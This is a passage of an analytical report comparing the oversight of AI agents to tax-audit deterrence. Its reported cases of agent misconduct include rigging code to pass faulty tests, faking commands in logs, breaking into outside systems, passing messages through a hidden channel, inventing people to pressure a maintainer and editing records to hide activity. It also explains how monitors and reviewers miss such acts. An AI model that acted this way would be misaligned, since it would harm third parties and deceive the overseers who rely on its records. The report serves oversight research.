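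Reviewers could also open the most suspicious flags first. If half of the genuine cases were among the 2,000 flags with the highest severity scores, p would rise to 36%. Reviewers would still open about 440 flags for every genuine case, which makes it hard to stay attentive. If they also misjudged 20% of the harmless sessions, they would report about 400 false cases a day alongside the few real ones, and somebody would have to check those too.

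If a company reviewed every flag in order rather than discarding some, its reviewers would not reach the flags raised on day 30 until about day 150.

### How much developers say they monitor

*How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by a member of OpenAI's staff, says that the company monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor sees everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. By the time of the post, the monitor had caught agents disguising commands to get around monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet, but it had not caught any sabotage or scheming.

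According to IT Brief Australia's account of OpenAI's figures, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, and at most about one for every 10,000 sessions. A small team could look into all of them, unlike the overflowing queue in the example. If the figures are right, p for this work depends almost entirely on how much the monitor misses and how well reviewers judge what it flags.

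The low number of alerts could mean that agents rarely misbehave seriously, or that the monitor misses misbehaviour or underrates its severity. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged everything its employees had independently reported. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only obvious cases.

A better test uses synthetic attacks, which are transcripts researchers write to include the kind of harm a misbehaving agent might do. OpenAI and Anthropic both run these tests. But GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes only how often its monitors flag these transcripts, and later filters can discard a flag before a person sees it. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the filters dropped a third of those, only 60% of the attacks would reach a reviewer.

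GovAI asks developers to publish the share of agents' output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Multiplying the three shares gives p, the probability that reviewers escalate an attack, if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. As far as GovAI knows, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published anything about this kind of monitoring, and neither has published enough for an outsider to calculate p.

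Readers of OpenAI's post worried that a model might not report misbehaviour by another copy of itself. The post's author replied that several monitors, including older models, check each session. Using several monitors helps less if they all miss the same misbehaviour.

### Code review under a productivity target

The clearest evidence that AI agents can produce more work than humans can review comes from ordinary programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The data cover 196,212 code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

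The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
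| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share of changes that people reviewed fell by almost a quarter, even though no reviewers lost their jobs.

Sensitivity may have fallen too. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, so silent approval is only a rough sign that nobody read it. Similarly, when an agent asks its user for permission to run a command, the log records that the user clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request. A company could test whether users read these requests by inserting some that any attentive person would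 refuse and counting how many people approve them.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

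These measures are also better at revealing accidents than misbehaviour. An ordinary bug eventually breaks something, and someone goes back to fix it. If an agent deliberately hid a security hole, the program would keep working, and nobody would have a reason to undo the change.

This was one company, and an unusually favourable one for AI, with no limits on how much its engineers could use the tools. Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is less precise. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, and warns that the growing volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Because the researchers chose people with heavy review loads, the interviews can't show how common these problems are. The company StrongDM has stopped trying to keep up, and its instructions to agents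 forbid human review of code. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

### An alert that staff reviewed and set aside

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but they had used an internal store of software packages to post messages to each other.

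Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. A person reading one a minute would need about 29 working weeks to read them all.

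OpenAI could learn that something was wrong without reading them all. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June alert, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is the source for its first contact with Hugging Face.

| 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
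|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package store had failed under heavy use by agents | Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and tests resumed |
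| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The first message on the board dates from 12 May, so OpenAI took 69 days to understand what the agents were doing. By then the victim had announced the attack.

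On 27 June the software flagged the activity and a person opened the flag. The process failed at the last step, when staff judged the activity not serious enough to stop the test. More reviewers would have helped only if the staff on call were too busy to investigate properly, which isn't clear from the published accounts.

The formula leaves out whether reviewers' findings reach someone with the authority to act. Someone noticed the behaviour in May, but the people who later led the response did not know about it. If only half of findings reach such a person, the useful detection probability in the example falls from 14% to 7%.

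Monitoring also varied between kinds of work. OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI states in its technical report that it later ran its automatic review system on some of the sessions, and that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This implies that the system was not checking those sessions in July, four months after OpenAI reported 99.9% coverage of internal coding.

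Reviewers can't always trust the records they review, either. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts, agents pretended to run one command while running another. The examples the investigators saw were tests that a reader would easily notice. OpenAI reports that no attempt to tamper with the records affected the logs its monitors see. Both reports can be true if the logs accurately recorded output that the agents had faked.

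The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its account of the incident, so the detection dates are based only on what OpenAI reported.

### From breach to notification in Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives an unusually exact account of what happened next, based on documents that the government later gave to parliament.

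| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | 1 |
| It confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |
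| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 4 |

The first 54 days passed before OpenAI detected the Medicare breach. It found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI began that review after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so without that attack the Medicare breach might have stayed undetected much longer. A developer that keeps old sessions can check them again with a better monitor and a clearer idea of what to look for, although this can't undo what the agent did in the meantime.

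The next 29 days were reporting delay, which doesn't depend on how well the monitor works. OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A developer has reason to check before accusing its own agent of a break-in. If checking was slow because too few people were available, review capacity mattered here too. But the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same weakness. OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and confirmed the details later.

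The company then sent its warning to a public mailbox for security tips, which Services Australia staff check once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and how the company gave notice unacceptable.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for publishing such incidents. According to a government adviser's summary of news reports, quoted in Information Age, the deadline is six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email.

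### What a government can check

Services Australia could check OpenAI's report against evidence that did not come from OpenAI, because the agent had broken into the agency's own server. Its specialists reproduced the weakness, then searched the server's logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. But the agency had apparently not noticed the break-in during the 83 days before OpenAI's email. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched earlier that year, played no part in the initial checks.

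When misbehaviour stays inside a developer's own systems, as the message board did at first, no outside record exists. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, covers a closely related subject, how far AI developers have automated their own research. It says that information on this comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. The METR and Redwood investigation shows that outsiders can learn a great deal when a company gives them access. But it took three specialists six days to study mainly one week of an already known incident, using data that OpenAI chose to provide.

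A government would need far more staff to measure misbehaviour by reading sessions at random than to test the developer's monitoring. If 10 sessions in a million contain misbehaviour, staff would have to read about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, even if they never missed anything. To test the monitoring, the government could run about 400 synthetic attacks and estimate the share that reaches a human reviewer to within five percentage points.

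That test would not have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach. To check whether a developer reports what it finds, a government would need the developer's dated list of the cases its reviewers escalated. It would also need staff with enough access to compare a sample of those cases with the original logs.

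## Which enforcement results hold for AI agents

The formula p = c × d applies to AI agents as it does to taxpayers, because it does not depend on why anyone breaks a rule. But a loss of examiners encourages violations only if those being watched notice that detection has become less likely and weigh that risk against a penalty. The tax models also assume that violators are separate people who decide for themselves, and that a late audit can still recover the money. None of these four assumptions holds fully for AI agents.

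### Do agents respond to the chance of detection?

Taxpayers hear about audits from the news, friends and tax preparers, but an AI agent can learn about oversight only from its training, its instructions and what it reads while it works. If a company dismisses half its reviewers and nothing the agents read reveals this, the same model doing the same work should misbehave as often as before. The company will catch less of the misbehaviour, but it has no reason to expect more until it trains a new model under the weaker checks.

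Researchers have tested whether agents behave better when their instructions mention an observer. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. It cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, each time by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. Ghosh then repeated the tasks with one extra sentence in the instructions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested a "guardian cue", a sign that someone was overseeing the work, on three other models.

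| Model | What the researchers added | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 37% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A person will review the work | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | "This session is recorded." | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 37% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 | Guardian cue | 97% | 75% |
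| DeepSeek | Guardian cue | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen | Guardian cue | 68% | 70% |

The most effective sentence stated a plain rule and did not mention an observer. If Sonnet had been avoiding detection, naming a reviewer should have worked at least as well. The notices may have worked mainly by reminding the model what it was supposed to do.

Ghosh tested whether the agent behaved well only because it was being recorded, by offering it a second tool for running commands and falsely describing that tool as unrecorded. The agent cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the recording notice. It wrote none of the four cheats with the supposedly unrecorded tool, although it had used that tool to explore the problem before one of them. The experiment was large enough to rule out a full return to the original rate of cheating, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting a rise half that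 size.

Other attempts to influence models this way have failed. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers added hints to questions and checked whether models mentioned them in their reasoning. Models did so 20.7% of the time, and 21.8% of the time when told that someone was observing their reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) came closer to the economic model by telling AI models how likely an audit was and how large the fine would be. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that favoured certified suppliers. The cheapest certified offer cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time when it was told that the regulation required one and no fine was mentioned. When it was also told that an audit was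 unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it chose a certified supplier 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, that rate returned to 100%.

The smaller fine only equals the saving, so breaking the rule would be profitable on average at any audit rate below 100%. Gemini's response to the two fines therefore fits the deterrence threshold, but its perfect compliance with no fine does not, because a violation then appeared to cost nothing. Okamoto and colleagues compare Gemini's lower compliance under the small fine to a study of daycare centres, where a fine for collecting children late led more parents to arrive late, apparently because they saw it as a price. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, however, complied every time with or without the small fine.

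The experiment can't separate the effect of the chance of an audit from the effect of the size of the fine, because the two rose together. Each percentage comes from at most 25 trials. But the results suggest that a company with few reviewers should be careful about telling its agents how few it has.

### Tests that agents recognise

Studies that Ghosh reviews found that models can tell when researchers are testing them, an ability called evaluation awareness, and can behave differently when they believe someone is observing them. A factory that cleans up on inspection days causes the same problem for a pollution regulator.

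Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the sessions it takes to be real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, its developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.05%, even though the agent misbehaves just as often in real work.

How often this happens is unclear. In *CheatBench* (2026), which compares nine agents, those that said they suspected an honesty test did not cheat less. But they may have said so on the tasks where cheating was most tempting, and an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

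A developer could try to make tests indistinguishable from real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a theoretical paper, analyses an agent that can't tell the two apart and has aims that conflict with its overseer's. Such an agent will sometimes misbehave in a test and reveal itself, and will sometimes behave well in real work in case it is a test. Random audits deter tax evasion for a similar reason, but a tax agency audits real returns, whereas a developer has to build convincing tests.

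### Errors, shortcuts and concealment

Penalties could deter AI agents from taking shortcuts and from strategic concealment, but they would not prevent errors. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread a name has made an error. An agent that rigs its code to pass a faulty test has taken a shortcut, earning the reward for finishing a task without doing the work. In strategic concealment, the agent also acts to stop its overseer from finding out.

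Most of the violations in these experiments were shortcuts that the agents did little to hide. When Ghosh asked for a final report after each task, the agents admitted the special case in all 55 instances of cheating, but Sonnet and the larger model Opus mentioned it in none of 52 instances when no report was requested. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiments, the agents' reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations.

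A developer short of reviewers could therefore find many shortcuts by asking its agents what they did, whereas a tax agency would learn little by asking evaders. The method relies on agents answering honestly, so it is weakest against agents that conceal what they did. Some models can evade monitors, and research that Ghosh cites found that too much training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its intent.

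Warnings also have to come early, because in 16 of the 55 cases the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before running any tests.

### What replaces a fine

An agent has no money to lose. Its developer can retrain the model, restrict what it may do or withdraw it.

Retraining changes the model directly rather than deterring it with the threat of a penalty. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In this sense, a penalty can work on an agent that has never considered the risk of detection.

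Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such penalties in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models with an imperfect automated grader, which the models could satisfy without giving better answers. They audited a random share of answers, replacing the score with one from more reliable graders and deducting a fine if the original had been much too high. They compared frequent small fines with rare large ones, keeping the product of audit probability and fine size constant. In Becker's theory, the two should deter equally.

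Frequent, smaller fines worked better than rare, larger ones. When audits covered 20% of answers, AI judges preferred the model's answers after this training to its earlier ones 71.4% of the time. With audits of 2% and fines ten times as large, the figure was 67.2%, compared with 66.6% with no audits. Cutting audits tenfold therefore lost almost nine-tenths of the benefit, despite the larger fines. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the erratic training signal from a few very large fines. More audits also gave the models more accurate scores to learn from, although at a 5% audit rate accurate scores without fines helped only slightly. The models had 1 to 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the result may not hold for much larger models.

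Harsher penalties can also weaken checking when the auditor is itself a model in training. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a game between an AI that answers questions and an AI auditor that earns a reward for catching bad answers but pays for each check. In equilibrium the auditor checks a share of answers equal to

appeal of a bad answer / (reward for a good answer − reward for a bad answer that the auditor catches).

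If the appeal is 2 and the difference in rewards is 10, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling the difference halves the checks to 10%, but the share of bad answers stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's own rewards. Graetz and colleagues' tax agency responded the same way when fines rose. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. On programming tasks, this reduced false answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives.

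Restriction and withdrawal protect people whether or not the agent cares about being restricted or withdrawn, and they work against errors too. An agent without internet access can't send files to strangers. There is little evidence that the threat of withdrawal deters misbehaviour. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reported cheating rates of 67% with a threat of shutdown and 68% without one, but it used the threat as a source of stress, not as a punishment for cheating.

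A marketplace can instead lower the reputation of a selling agent that draws complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) calculates the harm from an agent that lies just often enough to stay within the tolerated rate of complaints. The harm almost quadruples, from 0.023 to 0.088 on the paper's scale, if the probability of detecting a lie drops to 30%. A language model told to follow this strategy lied far too often and lost its reputation, so it was worse at calculating how often to lie than the theory assumes.

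### A model of repeated monitoring

*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) models an overseer who penalises an agent by restricting it. The paper is mainly a mathematical study of when one source of information can replace another for every decision, and monitoring is one application. The agent either works honestly or deviates in one of two ways. After each task, a monitor gives one of two inconclusive signals, one of which is a warning. The overseer reviews n tasks together and restricts the agent if any of them produced a warning.

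In Liu's example, the warning follows 40% of tasks with the first kind of deviation and 73% with the second. (His text names the other signal as the warning, but these are the probabilities in his formulas.) If deviating brings a gain g and restriction costs the agent L, the rule deters the first kind of deviation when

g ≤ δⁿ × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) × L.

The part in brackets is the chance of at least one warning in n tasks. The factor δ is below 1 because a penalty matters less with each period of delay. A longer wait between reviews makes a warning more likely but postpones the penalty. If δ is 0.9, reviewing after every task deters gains of up to 36% of L, compared with 57% when reviewing every three tasks and 35% when reviewing every ten. If a shortage of reviewers stretched the interval from three tasks to ten, the agent's loss from restriction would have to be 2.9 times the gain, instead of 1.75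 times, to deter misbehaviour.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which are a serious problem in this example. The warning follows 50% of honest tasks but only 40% of tasks with the first kind of deviation. After three tasks, the overseer has restricted 87.5% of honest agents and 78.4% of those that deviate in the first way. Deviating in this way makes restriction less likely, so no value of L can deter it. Using the other signal as the warning creates the same problem for the second kind of deviation instead.

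Deterrence depends on the difference between an agent's risk of restriction after a violation and its risk after honest work. A real monitor should distinguish violations from honest work much better than the one in Liu's example, but false alarms that lead to restrictions still weaken deterrence and add to the reviewers' queue. Liu also assumes that the agent prefers to avoid restriction. Whether it does depends on how its developer trained it.

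### Many copies of one model

An audit of one taxpayer reveals little about the next, but copies of one AI model share the same tendencies. Suppose that a company's agents misbehave in 1% of a million daily sessions, and that a reviewer who reads such a session recognises the problem half the time. A random sample of 600 sessions will reveal at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)^600 ≈ 95%.

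The formula does not include the total number of sessions, so the same 600 reviews would be enough for a hundred million sessions. A company whose work grows faster than its staff can therefore still discover common faults. But 600 reviews have only a 0.3% chance of revealing misbehaviour that occurs in 1 session in 100,000.

The arithmetic would be the same for 600 random tax audits, but a tax agency that discovers a common scheme still has to pursue each evader, whereas a developer can retrain one model and replace every copy.

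Finding the fault does not prevent every harm it causes. On the day of the sample, the agents misbehave in 10,000 sessions and reviewers recognise about three of them, so any one case has about a 0.03% chance of detection. The agents keep misbehaving each day until the developer has a repair that works.

The sample also has to include the conditions that trigger the fault. When Okamoto and colleagues described the regulation in neutral terms and mentioned a small, unlikely fine, none of the 12 models complied more than 9% of the time if the user cited an urgent deadline. A review of sessions from a week without urgent deadlines could miss this. Results for one model are also a poor guide to related models. On tasks with one altered test, Sonnet cheated 43% of the time and Opus 6%.

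Agents that can communicate may also copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a warning from an honest agent in a team's chat reduced cheating by its teammates, but a warning in the team's written record did not. If agents work in teams of 20 and members of the same team all behave alike, 600 sessions from 30 whole teams give only 30 independent observations. If 1% of teams misbehave, that sample has only a 26% chance of including one of them. Choosing sessions at random across all the teams avoids most of this loss.

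### Harm that detection cannot undo

A tax audit two years late can still recover the tax with interest, but if an agent publishes patients' records, finding out two years later does not make them private again. Late detection may still help the developer correct the model.

Reviewers are therefore more useful before an irreversible action than after it. Suppose the million daily sessions include 10,000 irreversible actions, and reviewers can check 2,000 items. If they checked sessions at random, they would see about 0.2% of those actions. If software held every irreversible action for approval, they could check 20% of them before they happened. The company would have to block the rest, delay them, or let them through unchecked. The software would also have to recognise irreversible actions, but an agent can do lasting damage through steps that look routine.

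The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came close to such damage in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that seven models attempted in 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. After someone challenged the proposal, the agent concealed what it had done by editing its earlier activity to look harmless.

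The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. If the maintainer had accepted the code, stopping the runs would not have removed it from the computers of people who had installed it. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

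### What 122 test runs can establish

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Its figures imply the following division between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These runs show that Mythos 5 can deceive real people in pursuit of a task without being instructed to, since one clear case is enough to show that. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would. If the 43 runs were independent, a rate of 9 in 43 would be compatible with a true rate between 11% and 35%. The uncertainty is wider than that because the runs were not independent. AISI reports that the actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. That agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and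 used them.

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 28% of runs would still have a 5% chance of showing no misbehaviour in nine runs.

The results also don't give a rate for ordinary use. Besides the open internet and missing filters, some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. An agent with that belief might do things it would avoid if it knew the people were real, so evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous as well as less.

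### How far the tax analogy goes

The best argument for the analogy is that an overseer does not need to know what goes on inside an agent. If agents break more rules when they read that audits are unlikely, the prospect of an audit deters them, whatever the mechanism. Some results closely resemble human deterrence. When Okamoto and colleagues told xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had paid a fine, its compliance rose from 8% to 92%, although nobody had examined Grok itself. When Wang and colleagues audited answers above a fixed threshold of suspicion, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, as happens with tax returns, though this could be chance.

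Human enforcement methods also transfer well to AI agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits, so that agents can't learn to behave only when they expect scrutiny, and penalties that increase with the strength of the evidence. Some methods are more powerful with agents than with people. For example, an overseer can replay an agent's session with one detail changed to see what caused its behaviour, which is impossible with a person.

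Estimates from tax enforcement, such as the indirect revenue from each dollar of audits, can't predict how much more agents will misbehave when review falls. The experiments show that enforcement can make agents either more or less compliant. A small fine made several models less compliant, and a plain rule worked better than a warning about reviewers. A taxpayer who fears losing money this year will probably fear it next year, but an agent's response depends on its training and the wording of its instructions, and a new version of the model can change it suddenly.

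Taxpayers differ in how far oversight must fall before they cheat, but copies of one model that read the same instructions may share a threshold, and could all start to misbehave at once. Randomness reduces this risk, since even identical copies of Gemini complied in some trials and not in others. But a developer that has seen no increase in misbehaviour after one cut in review still has little assurance about the next cut.
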